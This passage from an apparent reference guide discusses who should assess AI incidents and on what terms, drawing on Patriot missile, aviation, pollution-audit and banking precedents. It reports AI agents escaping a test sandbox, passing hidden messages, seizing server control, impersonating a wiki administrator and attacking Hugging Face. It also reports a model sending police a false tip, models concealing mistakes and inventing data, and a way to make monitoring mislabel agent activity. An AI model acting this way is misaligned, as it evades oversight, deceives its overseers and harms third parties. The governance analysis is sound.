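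Insiders supplied some of the best evidence against their own figures. The Patriot office's chief engineer told GAO that the system would record a kill even if the missile exploded at up to six times the distance needed to destroy a Scud. Some Scuds that no Patriot had engaged also broke up or failed to explode. The House committee pointed out that the Army would have cited this as evidence of a kill if a Patriot had been fired.

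### The television tapes

A separate dispute was about which records to examine. News crews had filmed many of the engagements, and Lewis and Postol (1993), in *Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War*, used the tapes to judge whether Patriots had hit anything.

In the news footage Lewis and Postol studied, a Patriot's explosion appears as a fireball. The footage has 30 frames a second, and a Scud 10 to 12 kilometres up, filmed from the side, moves about 70 metres between frames. Lewis and Postol measured the distance from the Scud to the fireball in the first frame that showed the fireball. They counted a clear miss only if that distance was at least three times as far as the Scud moved between frames. The Patriot could have exploded at any moment since the previous frame, so the actual gap might have been up to 70 metres smaller. That still leaves at least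 140 metres or so, and a Patriot is lethal only within 5 to 10 metres. Of 32 attempted interceptions, 24 were clear misses. In the other eight, the fireball covered the Scud, so they looked at what happened next, such as whether the warhead carried on to the ground and exploded.

Lewis and Postol scored 29 engagements by combining these with other Scuds they could judge from flashes or damage on the ground. They counted 28 failures, one unclear case and no destroyed warheads. The Army's 59% success rate allows for only 18 failures in the whole war, so the two assessments can't both be right, even if Patriots stopped every Scud that nobody filmed. The contradiction is much smaller if one counts only the 19 engagements with a flash or extensive damage on the ground. But the Army's figure would then require Patriots to have succeeded in almost all the other engagements.

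The Army did not use the tapes to score any engagement. A study it commissioned from its White Sands test range concluded that the tapes could reveal nothing useful about performance. Sullivan and colleagues, who reviewed the dispute after serving on a panel of the American Physical Society, describe that study as "cursory at best" and agree that it relied almost entirely on edited news broadcasts. Peter Zimmerman, a physicist then at a Washington think tank, had a better objection. He argued that at 30 frames a second, a successful interception will nearly always look like a late explosion behind the Scud. Sullivan and colleagues accept this but think it irrelevant, because the misses Lewis and Postol counted were too large for a one-frame delay to explain.

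Postol had a stake as well, because he had published an article attacking the Army's figures before his work on the tapes appeared. Sullivan and colleagues checked the method but did not measure the tapes, and one of the six had reservations about whether the bright object on them was the warhead. Robert Stein, a Raytheon engineer, co-wrote a 43-page reply to the review with Kantelis and Zimmerman, *Response to Science & Global Security Article* (1999). The society had offered to study the tapes together with the Army's classified records, but the Defense Department answered in 1994 that another review would add little. Still, the case against the Army's figure does not depend on Postol, because GAO and Hildreth worked from the Army's own records.

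Sullivan and colleagues think insiders should be heavily involved in analysing a weapon during a war, when it needs quick repairs. But they consider it a mistake to let only the program office and the manufacturer judge the weapon after the war, however competent and well-meaning both are. The same division makes sense for an AI incident. The developer's engineers should contain it, but somebody else should also judge what it shows about the model.

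### OpenAI's early warnings

OpenAI's agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July 2026, during a test of their hacking skill. By then the company had been receiving warnings for weeks.

In May, agents in training began leaving messages for one another on an internal server meant to supply them with software packages. By 26 May, some had used the server to reach the internet. Around that time, an internal team noticed some forbidden internet access and an agent using the messages. On 27 June, a security tool flagged activity inside the research network. Staff traced it to a hacking test and saw that agents were using the server both as a message board and as a route to other machines. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

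The server failed late on 4 July. This time, investigating staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. They took the server offline, closed the gaps they had found and reported the flaw to the software's developer. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and by early on 8 July agents were back on the internet. OpenAI writes that the message board and its significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" when staff were dealing with the failed server.

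After a break-in, earlier alerts look like obvious warnings, but a fair judgement of the reviewers depends on what they could have known on the day. On 27 June they knew that agents in a hacking test were probing the network and passing messages. They apparently did not know that agents had taken control of the server the day before, and they could not have known which flaws agents would discover in July. Hacking tests produce a lot of activity that looks like hacking, so letting the run continue was a mistake that careful people could make. How bad a mistake it was depends on how many similar alerts staff saw in an ordinary month and how many of those turned out to be harmless.

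Staff had less excuse on 5 July, because this was the second alert in little over a week and they now knew that agents had taken over a server meant only to supply them with software. They didn't need to foresee the attack on Hugging Face to recognise that they should investigate the agents' behaviour before resuming the tests. But they repaired the server and restarted the tests, much as they might have after any other outage.

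It is hard to say how much of this was due to OpenAI's stake. People who wanted the test results had a reason to keep going, but so did anyone who sincerely believed the repairs had worked. Much of the failure was in how information was shared and understood. Some staff had noticed the messages in May and others had identified the message board on 27 June, but the leaders dealing with the outage in July either did not know about it or did not see why it mattered. An organisation with nothing to gain could fail in the same way. The timing can't have helped, since 27 June was a Saturday and the server failed on a public holiday.

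The stake is easier to see in how OpenAI described the attack afterwards. It attributed the agents' behaviour to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", including impossible tasks in the test. But neither the impossible tasks nor the agents' probing of off-limits infrastructure sounds like bad luck. By OpenAI's own count, no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and the probing had increased over one of the training runs behind the main model involved. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have caught the activity more than a day before the breach. This may well be true, but OpenAI expanded the monitoring after the attack, so catching that same attack is an easy test.

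On the other hand, OpenAI published the advice of 27 June, which a company that cared only about its image would have left out. But OpenAI knew that Wijk and colleagues would publish their own account, so leaving out the advice would have been risky.

In June, the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm. This makes it harder for an assessor's stake to influence the decision, although staff who want a run to continue could still be too quick to call an alert false.

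### A false tip and a dispute over harm

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

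In one case, on 18 July, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was working on an assignment to invent example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One of the pages belonged to the Philadelphia police, who use it to collect information about unsolved murders. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the model sent in a false tip, posing as a person who might know something about an unsolved murder.

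Anthropic had a reasonable case for calling the impact of its model's false homicide tip minimal. The tip was marked as spam and does not seem to have diverted police resources, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*. The police, however, called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable and pointed out that such "cases involve real victims, grieving families." Anthropic told them about the tip on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), 81 days after the model sent it. Mitchell reports that the company took more than two months to find out, so most of the delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew about it.

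The two sides hardly disagree about the facts. Anthropic judged the incident by how much damage it did, while the police also considered what it could have done and how long they went without knowing. A false tip that nobody can trace for months might send detectives after the wrong person. The tip line's filtering made this one harmless, so Anthropic got some of the credit for someone else's safeguard. Judging by damage suits Anthropic's stake, but it is also a common way to rate incidents, and someone with no connection to the company might have chosen it too. The police also have a stake, since they need people to trust the tip line and lose nothing by criticising an AI company in public.

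Anthropic scanned its transcripts in August and found nothing else as severe as the break-ins. A false tip is less severe than a break-in, so the scan could have passed over one and Anthropic's statement about the results would still be true. Searching for the worst incidents is sensible after a break-in, but it is little help in finding out how often a model does smaller things that nobody asked for.

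Evaluators, like developers, sometimes have to review incidents in their own work. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). In such a case, the evaluator benefits if people blame the model, while the model's developer benefits if they blame the test. Anthropic's July break-ins involved a similar split in interests. Anthropic said that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test connected to the internet, as Axios reported in *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The partner might have described the misunderstanding differently. When two organisations share responsibility for a test, it is worth getting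 a separate account from each and comparing them.

### Why the stake is hard to isolate

Insiders may be lenient because they have something to protect, but in all three cases they also differ from outsiders in what they know and how much time they have. Any of these differences could explain the leniency.

Israeli officials credited the Patriot with destroying one or two warheads at most, far fewer than the US Army did. They had less reason to defend the missile, since they had not built it and the Scuds were hitting their own cities. But they also had better evidence. They inspected the damage soon after each attack, mostly in and around Tel Aviv, where craters were easy to find, whereas the US engineer in Saudi Arabia arrived days or weeks afterward. The Israelis also counted any explosion on the ground as a failure, while the Army counted only damage from warheads. With Israel's evidence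 and definition, the Army might have reported a much lower figure even if its stake had been the same.

OpenAI's on-call staff had to decide how to respond to a live alert, while the people who later explained the staff's mistake had weeks, far more logs and knowledge of how the incident ended. An outside evaluator on call that Saturday might have given the same advice. Anthropic and the Philadelphia police had different stakes, but they also differed in what they knew about the model and in what they considered harm.

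Such cases are also a skewed sample. The Patriot figures became famous because they were so inaccurate, and people studied OpenAI's June decision because of what happened in July. Engineers at every large developer probably dismiss alerts every day, and most of those decisions are correct and go unreported. Three well-known failures are therefore weak evidence of how often insiders misread their records. They are more useful for showing where a misreading can happen, such as in a rule that counts missing evidence as success.

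The Patriot case comes closest to isolating the effect of an assessor's stake, because GAO and Hildreth worked largely from the Army's own records. But the Army produced its first figures soon after the war, while its critics had a year to find faults in them. Researchers assigned auditors and forensic experts to sides at random, which nobody can do in a missile program or an AI company.

### Incidents that stay inside the company

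In each of these cases, outsiders eventually had a record to read, which required somebody to disclose the incident. A stake can have more effect on disclosure than on any later step, because nobody can dispute the reading of a record they don't know exists.

On 16 September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six more incidents. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes models that tried to conceal mistakes, invented earnings data they could not find, and uploaded files to public websites without asking the user. The earliest incident dated from October 2025 and became public about eleven months later. In one of the six, models passed requests and answers between separate training exercises through the same kind of internal message board that featured in the Hugging Face attack.

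OpenAI also announced rules for disclosing future incidents. Any employee can flag a suspected incident, and the safety and alignment teams then review it. OpenAI promises to publish an incident within six business days if it is ready to disclose, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases involving third parties will generally take longer, and security or legal obligations can delay the details of any incident. OpenAI says it favours disclosure even when the significance of an incident is unclear.

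These commitments are useful because a fixed deadline makes it harder for a company to wait for a convenient moment. But incidents that affected someone outside the company are the most likely to be left without a short deadline, and the company also has the most reason to keep them quiet. There is a good argument for delay, since publishing a security flaw before its owner has fixed it helps attackers. One solution would be to tell the affected party at once and the public later. OpenAI says it may publish an initial notice before an investigation is finished, which allows for something like this.

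Employees who think OpenAI is wrong to withhold an incident can take it to senior leadership. This protects against a cautious middle manager, but it doesn't help much if senior leaders are reluctant themselves.

Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that no industry-wide framework sets explicit disclosure standards. But Wei and Heim report that by November 2025, China, the European Union, California and South Korea had adopted reporting requirements for general-purpose AI, although the EU's had not yet taken effect. California's law requires developers of the most advanced models to report certain safety incidents to the state.

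Stakes remain a problem even when reporting is compulsory. Wei and Heim explain that a system meant to help an industry learn from its mistakes often needs different rules from one meant to punish them, because people are less willing to volunteer information that could get them fined. A regulator may also prefer not to invite reports that would make its own supervision look poor. US aviation dealt with this by having NASA, which does not regulate airlines, run its voluntary reporting system. NASA can guarantee anonymity to the people who report, and Wei and Heim consider its system the gold standard for voluntary reporting. No equivalent exists for the engineers who see AI incidents first. Public databases of AI incidents cannot substitute for one, because they often lack the information needed to learn from an incident, and most of the top contributors to the best known database come from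 civil society.

Until disclosure is more consistent, the number of incidents a company publishes is a poor guide to how safe its models are. Suppose two developers each have 20 incidents in a year, and one publishes 15 while the other publishes three. The more open company will look five times as dangerous. The comparison is even less reliable if only one of them searches its transcripts for incidents, because a developer that never looks will have nothing to disclose and so can't miss a disclosure deadline.

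## Choosing who assesses and on what terms

A developer can give its records to the engineers who built the system, to strangers, or to someone in between. An assessor further from the developer usually has less to lose from a bad result, but also knows less about the system. Outsiders often have a different stake, because an assessor who doesn't need a salary from the developer may still need its permission to see the records.

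### From the builders to the government

The team that built a system understands it best and is usually the right one to contain an incident, but it also has the most reason to excuse the design.

A separate internal team, such as a safety or risk group, did not write the code but can open nearly all the same files as the developers. It still has the same employer, and can lose its independence if the group it assesses controls its budget. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, the investigating board found that NASA's safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for funding. It recommended a technical authority that headquarters would fund directly, with no responsibility for schedule or cost. An AI company could copy this by having its safety team report to the board of directors instead of to whoever is responsible for meeting the release date.

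An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a company with nearly the same access as its employees. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) dates the first case to March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents. Embedded evaluators can question staff, sit in meetings and test safeguards where they run. But they depend on the host for desks, laptops and permission to stay. Charnock and colleagues warn that staff may censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to channels the evaluators can't see, and that working inside a company for a long time can threaten an evaluator's independence.

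Banking offers some evidence for that last worry. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to examine how its supervisors had performed before the financial crisis. Beim described a habit of deferring to the banks, and one person he interviewed said they saw it set in within three weeks of starting the job.

A hired outside firm can bring more staff than a charity can afford, but it fails when the people doing the work care more about keeping the client than about getting the answer right. In September 2026 Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture to test its models and safeguards. Each company plans to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will fund the work directly,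 although it thinks pooled or government money would be better. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture has revenue of roughly $70 billion a year and could easily survive losing Anthropic as a client, but Faculty, the much smaller specialist unit that will lead the work, may have more to lose.

An unpaid outside group has no fee to lose, but it sees only what the developer shows it. METR (2026) took no payment for evaluating Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, and had access to the model and some information from Anthropic. Such a group depends on donors for money and on developers for access, and it may be too small to read more than a fraction of the records.

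Unlike the other assessors, a government body can have legal power to demand records and order changes. But it depends on budgets and politicians, and on hiring people who understand the systems. It can also see a problem and fail to act. Federal Reserve supervisors identified weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in 2023, but the Fed's own review concluded that they had not done enough to make the bank fix them.

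These categories overlap. Accenture is a hired firm that will also be embedded, and METR is an unpaid group that now has desks at Anthropic. An assessor's location mostly determines what it can learn, while its stake depends more on who chose it, who pays it and who can remove it.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

The strongest evidence on those terms comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to study 473 industrial plants that had to commission regular environmental audits. Normally, each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

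The researchers changed these terms for two years at about half the plants, picked at random. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants and paid the auditors from a central pool, with a fee fixed in advance and high enough to cover proper measurement. Engineers from independent colleges then repeated some of the readings at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

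Under the old terms, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot that damage people's lungs. Independent measurements found that 59% did. Many of the reported readings fell just below the legal limit, where an auditor would put an invented number. Under the new terms, auditors were 80% less likely to report an illegal reading as legal. Many auditors worked under both sets of terms in the same period and were more truthful under the new ones, so the improvement did not come from finding more honest people.

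The plants also responded to accurate audits by cutting pollution, which made the audits useful even to people who would never read them. Pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, enough to move a typical plant from the middle of the range to about the 42nd percentile. The worst polluters made most of the reductions.

The researchers introduced random assignment, the central pool and the re-checks together, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the improvement. The misreporting in Gujarat was also more blatant than the bias this reference mostly covers. An auditor who records a legal reading for a chimney that breaks the limit is usually lying, but a reviewer who codes an ambiguous transcript as minor may believe that rating. Moore and colleagues found that advisers favoured their clients even when their pay didn't reward it. New payment terms would probably do less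 about that kind of bias than they did about false readings, although random re-checks would catch both.

AI companies have copied little of this so far and still choose their own evaluators. METR runs on donations, so it doesn't need to charge fees, and Anthropic has endorsed pooled funding, but no pool exists. Re-checking should be the easiest part to copy, because a stored transcript, unlike a chimney's emissions, doesn't change between checks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR, Accenture and SecureBio (which works on biological risks) as current evaluators. Each could re-read a random sample of the others' cases with little effort. Random assignment is harder when so few groups are qualified, but even three could draw lots for the next incident.

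### Laws on independent verification

Several American states want to license assessors. Kalkar and colleagues describe an independent verification organisation as a licensed, expert body that judges whether an AI system meets set criteria for safety and trustworthiness. Under a California law from September 2026, an organisation can earn this status by demonstrating expertise, independence and documented methods, but developers do not have to use one. A companion law requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Connecticut can select up to five organisations for a pilot.

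Illinois will require large developers of the most advanced models to undergo a yearly audit from 2028. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require an assessment every six months by organisations licensed through the Commerce Department.

Licensing keeps out incompetent auditors but does less to counter an auditor's stake in the result. Auditors in Gujarat had the regulator's approval and still reported false figures. The Illinois law tells each developer to "annually retain a third party" for its audit (quoted in Charnock et al.). The developer will therefore choose its auditor and presumably pay the bill, the same arrangement that produced the false readings in Gujarat. Illinois has until 2028 to add a lottery or a central pool, and either would be easier to introduce before companies and auditors form long relationships.

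Kalkar and colleagues would also limit each verification to the version and use that the organisation examined, so a developer could not cite last year's clean result in support of this year's model. They point out that developers now largely control what evaluators assess, who does the testing and what becomes public. A financially independent assessor can still reach a misleading conclusion if the developer has chosen an easy question.

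### Letting the developer explain but not judge

An assessor who gets no help from the developer may misread the records through ignorance. Two American rules deal with this by giving an interested company a limited role.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, has only about 400 staff and cannot employ a specialist in every engine. It invites manufacturers, airlines and unions to join its investigations as "parties". Parties must send people with technical knowledge, and may not send lawyers or insurers, to help examine wreckage, interpret flight recorders and check facts. A party may also submit its own proposed findings, which become public. But the board's staff write the analysis, and its members decide the probable cause. US law bars people from using the board's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, so a manufacturer has less reason to dispute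 its wording.

The party system is weakest where investigators rely on a company to hand over documents. After TWA Flight 800 exploded in 1996, the board focused on how the Boeing 747's central fuel tank could have overheated. Boeing had studied heat around that tank in a military version of the aircraft in 1980, but the board did not know to ask for the study and did not receive it until 1999. The delay could have been an honest oversight, because a different part of Boeing handled the military aircraft.

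*Safety in the Skies* (Lebow et al., RAND, 1999) concluded that parties to an investigation who face large lawsuits have a conflict of interest that can threaten its integrity. It recommended that the National Transportation Safety Board make more use of independent engineers. Disciplining a party is also difficult. In 2024 Boeing gave reporters unpublished details about a panel that had blown off a 737 MAX in flight. The board cut off Boeing's access to investigative information but let it remain a party. Expelling Boeing could have deprived investigators of the people who knew how the panel was built.

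OpenAI had more influence over the Hugging Face investigation than an aircraft manufacturer has over a crash report. It set the investigation's date range, and after its feedback Wijk and colleagues revised the report's structure and tone as well as its facts. Such feedback can improve a report. If developers had to submit it in writing for publication, as parties to a crash investigation do with their proposed findings, readers could judge whether it had improved the report.

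The other rule, section 4171 of title 10 of the US Code, covers operational tests, where troops use a new weapon under realistic conditions. In major programmes, employees of the weapon's contractor may not help conduct the test, except by doing work they would also do in combat, such as maintenance. A contractor that helped develop the weapon may not help set the criteria for collecting data or judging performance. The Pentagon's testing director may not hire such a contractor to advise on the test unless the director states in writing that safeguards are sufficient to keep the contractor impartial.

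An earlier version of this statute was already in force when Raytheon helped the Army count the Patriot's successes, but it did not apply because it covers tests before full production, not reviews of how a weapon performed in a war. AI companies could leave the same gap if they invite outsiders to test models before release but review incidents themselves.

For an AI test, the weapons rule would let the developer's engineers keep the servers running but not decide what counts as a failure. The party system suits incidents better, since investigators will often need the engineers to explain the logs.

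### The dispute over METR

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. He named METR as an example and compared the plan to supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026) replied in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was not independent, large or powerful enough to check the company.

Gyges begins with friendships. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant would normally have to step aside from checking the books of people they had lived with or dated, and Gyges thinks many METR staff would have to step aside under the same rule. Gyges doesn't say which staff have such histories, so the claim justifies asking METR for a list of recusals but doesn't yet prove that METR needs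 one.

The argument about size is harder to answer. METR has told the press that it has about 35 employees, and only some of them evaluate models, while Anthropic employs thousands. Six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Six people can investigate a few questions well, but they can't watch a whole company, so a clean report from them covers only what they examined.

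Gyges argues that METR's refusal of cash means little when it accepts free computing credits, since credits are what AI companies sell. The credits for the Hugging Face investigation were a weak stake, but METR also says that companies have given it access and credits for research and engineering more generally. That is a larger stake, because an unfriendly developer could slow down work unrelated to the disputed assessment.

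Gyges also traces METR's donations. Coefficient Giving is a large funder of work on AI risk, and its main donors are investors in Anthropic. It supported the organisation that METR split from, and METR later received $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient had funded. Gyges suspects that Coefficient expected the money to reach METR but concedes that this cannot be proved. The sum is large for METR, since METR (2025) estimated that each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. It is less clear how the money would influence METR's judgements. Investors in Anthropic gain when the company looks safe, but these donors have also spent years paying people to look for dangers in AI.

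Gyges's final point seems the strongest, though Gyges considers it the least important. Unlike a bank, which cannot send its supervisors away, Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. METR's footnote to the Hugging Face report shows that this kind of dependence can affect an assessment.

### The case for letting evaluators in

Anthropic answers that outsiders without such access know too little. It says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors. It therefore wants evaluators to see the unpublished material and report "evidence and reasoned conclusions" to the public.

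The March pilot supports this argument. METR's employee found that changing a single setting could make Anthropic's monitoring software mislabel the activity of internal agents, so that it would probably go unmonitored. Charnock and colleagues report that METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's systems. An outsider testing the finished model over the internet would have had almost no chance of finding it. Wijk and colleagues make a similar case from their visit to OpenAI, which grew from two days to six because the company invited them back to clarify how it had built the datasets and to examine more complete ones.

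METR has also criticised Anthropic while depending on it. In May, METR (2026) wrote that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These criticisms show that METR does not simply approve whatever its host writes, but it could still be mildly biased, because an evaluator who slightly softened every criticism would still publish some.

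Anthropic's terms for assessors have improved, although from a low starting point. For the Mythos 5.2 summary, METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review, but that it removed nothing and they changed none of their conclusions. Under the October arrangement for embedded staff, Anthropic gave up its veto. Sizov (2026), writing in Ukrainian for InternetUA, reports that Anthropic may require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, and that METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions are justified.

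Removing the veto matters most, because a veto distorts the record even when nobody uses it on a particular report. If a developer can suppress bad assessments, readers learn very little from the good ones. Charnock and colleagues mention an exit clause, which would let a company withdraw before the evaluator publishes, as one option for reassuring nervous developers. That looks like a mistake for the same reason.

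Gyges and Anthropic are partly arguing about different things. METR has found problems and told the public about them, but it cannot stop a release or punish anyone, so Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors overstates its power. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that even talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies rarely make claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, wants companies to share more of the evidence. That would also make METR's stake less important, since other people could check its reading.

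### Stakes on the critical side

People who distrust AI companies also have a stake in the results. METR's purpose is to inform the public about the risks of advanced AI, and repeated findings that models are harmless would give donors less reason to pay for more evaluations. Staff who changed careers because they feared AI would also have to accept that they had overestimated the danger. Both pressures favour severe readings, unlike the need for access, which encourages leniency.

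These pressures may not cancel out, because they may affect different judgements. A group could exaggerate what future models could do while going easy on the company that gave it access. A reader who checks only whether METR is "too harsh" or "too soft" overall would miss this.

Gyges answers "No" to the question in the article's title and accuses METR of complicity in a lie, so retreating from that position would be embarrassing if the October terms turned out to work well. Accenture sells AI projects to businesses, so it gains when customers think the technology is safe. Anthropic is also in early discussions with Hugging Face about evaluation. Hugging Face knows better than most the harm a containment failure can do, because OpenAI's agents attacked it. It also publishes openly available models, which look better when companies that keep theirs private look careless.

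None of these interests disqualifies anyone, and a rule against strong opinions would exclude most people who know the subject. Kalkar and colleagues suggest a narrower safeguard, in which verifiers apply criteria set by lawmakers rather than deciding for themselves which risks deserve regulation. It also helps to have two assessors with different beliefs read the same records separately. If a sceptic and a worrier both call an incident serious, readers have little reason to be concerned about either assessor's prior beliefs.

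### Whether disclosure helps

METR discloses many of its ties, and Gyges gives it credit for candour. But disclosing a stake can make advice more biased, as Cain, Loewenstein and Moore showed in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Students guessed the value of coins in a jar after a brief look from a distance, with advice from other students who could examine the jar closely. Advisers who earned more when the guess was accurate suggested about $16 on average. Advisers who earned more when the guess was high suggested about $20 if the guesser did not know about this incentive, and about $24 if the guesser did.

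Disclosure may have made the advisers feel free to exaggerate, or they may have raised their figures because they expected the guessers to discount them. The guessers did discount the advice, but by less than the advisers had added, so they ended up worse off than without the disclosure. The effect may be much smaller for professional evaluators, who have reputations to protect and publish reasons that others can examine. Still, the experiment is a good reason not to assume that disclosure removes bias.

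*The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) found that when an adviser disclosed a conflict of interest, people trusted the adviser less but felt more pressure to follow the advice, partly because refusing would look like accusing the adviser of bias. The pressure eased when they could decide in private. A board of directors should therefore discuss an evaluator's report after the evaluator has left the room. Readers may also ignore disclosures. In a 2019 trial at a medical journal, John, Loewenstein and colleagues told only some peer reviewers about authors' conflicts of interest and found no detectable difference in how the two groups rated the manuscripts.

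In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest. Those who would have to disclose it were more likely to turn it down. This suggests that disclosure works best before an assessment starts, when an evaluator can still sell shares, refuse a gift or give the job to a colleague who doesn't know the people involved.

Disclosures are also more useful when they are specific. METR's footnote about future access is unusually frank, but to correct for that concern, readers need to know which judgement calls it affected and in which direction. A sentence such as "we moved this finding from the summary to page 40 after the company objected" would help them more than a general admission.

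### Terms to demand

A regulator, board or customer who plans to rely on an assessment can ask for these terms before the work begins:

- Someone other than the developer chooses the assessor, by lottery if several are qualified.
- The assessor's fee is fixed in advance and does not depend on the findings. It comes from a pool if one exists, and the report states the value of any free credits.
- The assessor gets the same access as the developer's own risk team, and a written reason for every refusal.
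- Access lasts for a fixed term, and the developer must explain publicly if it ends the arrangement early.
- The developer's engineers explain the records and correct errors in writing, but they don't set the criteria or write the analysis. The assessor publishes their comments.
- The developer has no veto and no right to withdraw before publication. It can redact only within categories agreed in advance.
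- A second assessor, who has not worked inside the company, re-reads a random sample of cases.
- Assessors hold no shares in the developer, step aside from work involving close friends, and wait at least a year before taking a job there.
- The report names the assessor's financial, social and ideological stakes, and says which judgement calls they may have affected.

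## Setting the scope and obtaining the full record

An independent assessor can still reach the wrong conclusion if someone else has chosen the records. Suppose 100 agents misbehave during a test, 60 of them openly and 40 while concealing it. The developer searches its logs for obvious signs of a break-in and hands over everything it finds, which is 54 of the open cases and six of the concealed ones. An assessor who reads all 60 transcripts correctly will report that 10% of the misbehaving agents hid what they were doing, when the true figure is 40%.

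A second assessor with the opposite stake would also get 10%, and their agreement would make the error look reliable. The developer may not have intended this, since someone has to choose the search terms and obvious terms miss the less obvious cases.

Limits on dates and questions can mislead in the same way. Investigators who start on the day of a break-in won't see the warnings from the month before, and those allowed to ask only about the test won't find faults in the training. The company under assessment usually has a lot of influence over all three choices, because at the start nobody else knows what records exist.

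The attack on Hugging Face illustrates this, because two reports on it came out on 26 August 2026. OpenAI wrote one, which covers events from April to July. Wijk and colleagues, from the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research, wrote the other after six days at OpenAI's offices.

### What METR asked for and what it got

On 28 July METR published a proposal for investigating such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted AI companies to log cases of agents misbehaving and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. METR had already documented 44 cases across the major developers. It accepted that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggested that narrower ones could establish the basic facts sooner.

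A day later, the investigators agreed on seven questions with OpenAI. Six resembled questions in METR's proposal: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid anything and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, which was whether the test itself, a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym, had contributed to the misbehaviour.

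| METR's July proposal | The August investigation |
|---|---|
| Run the models involved | Not possible for the main model |
| Read complete transcripts | About 80 at first, about 1,300 by the third visit |
| Interview staff | Nine researchers, in some depth |
| Search the training data for similar behaviour | Out of scope |
| Ask whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances | Out of scope |
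| Ask whether the planned fixes would work | Out of scope |

Some of these limits were reasonable. OpenAI had also locked its own researchers out of the main model, a sensible precaution after an attack, and nobody can study a model's training properly in six days. But it looks awkward that OpenAI added a question when the one about training was missing. The investigators reported that the test had helped to cause the behaviour. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs are impossible to break into in the intended way, which drove agents to look for ways to cheat. The investigators could not say how much the training had contributed.

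OpenAI supplied much of that missing explanation itself, writing that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around the rules. But readers have only the company's own account of how large a role training played.

The agreed questions also didn't cover whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. About two weeks after the reports appeared, *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) described another case in which OpenAI's agents had taken over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. In May, some of them had posed as the site's administrator. OpenAI seems to have known about this for months, yet neither August report named it. If the investigators had been free to ask about similar incidents, OpenAI would have found it harder to leave out the wiki case.

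### Where the dates fell

OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July. It chose the start date because agents first gained administrator control of an internal server that day, and the end date because it was the day of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. The transcripts supported the end date.

OpenAI gave the investigators only one transcript from before 7 July and assured them that no critical steps were missing. It had replaced the server on 6 July, which erased the agents' earlier messages from the live system. But OpenAI mentions in its report that staff preserved the old server's storage when they took it offline. The earlier messages may therefore still exist, and an investigator who learned of that copy should ask to see it.

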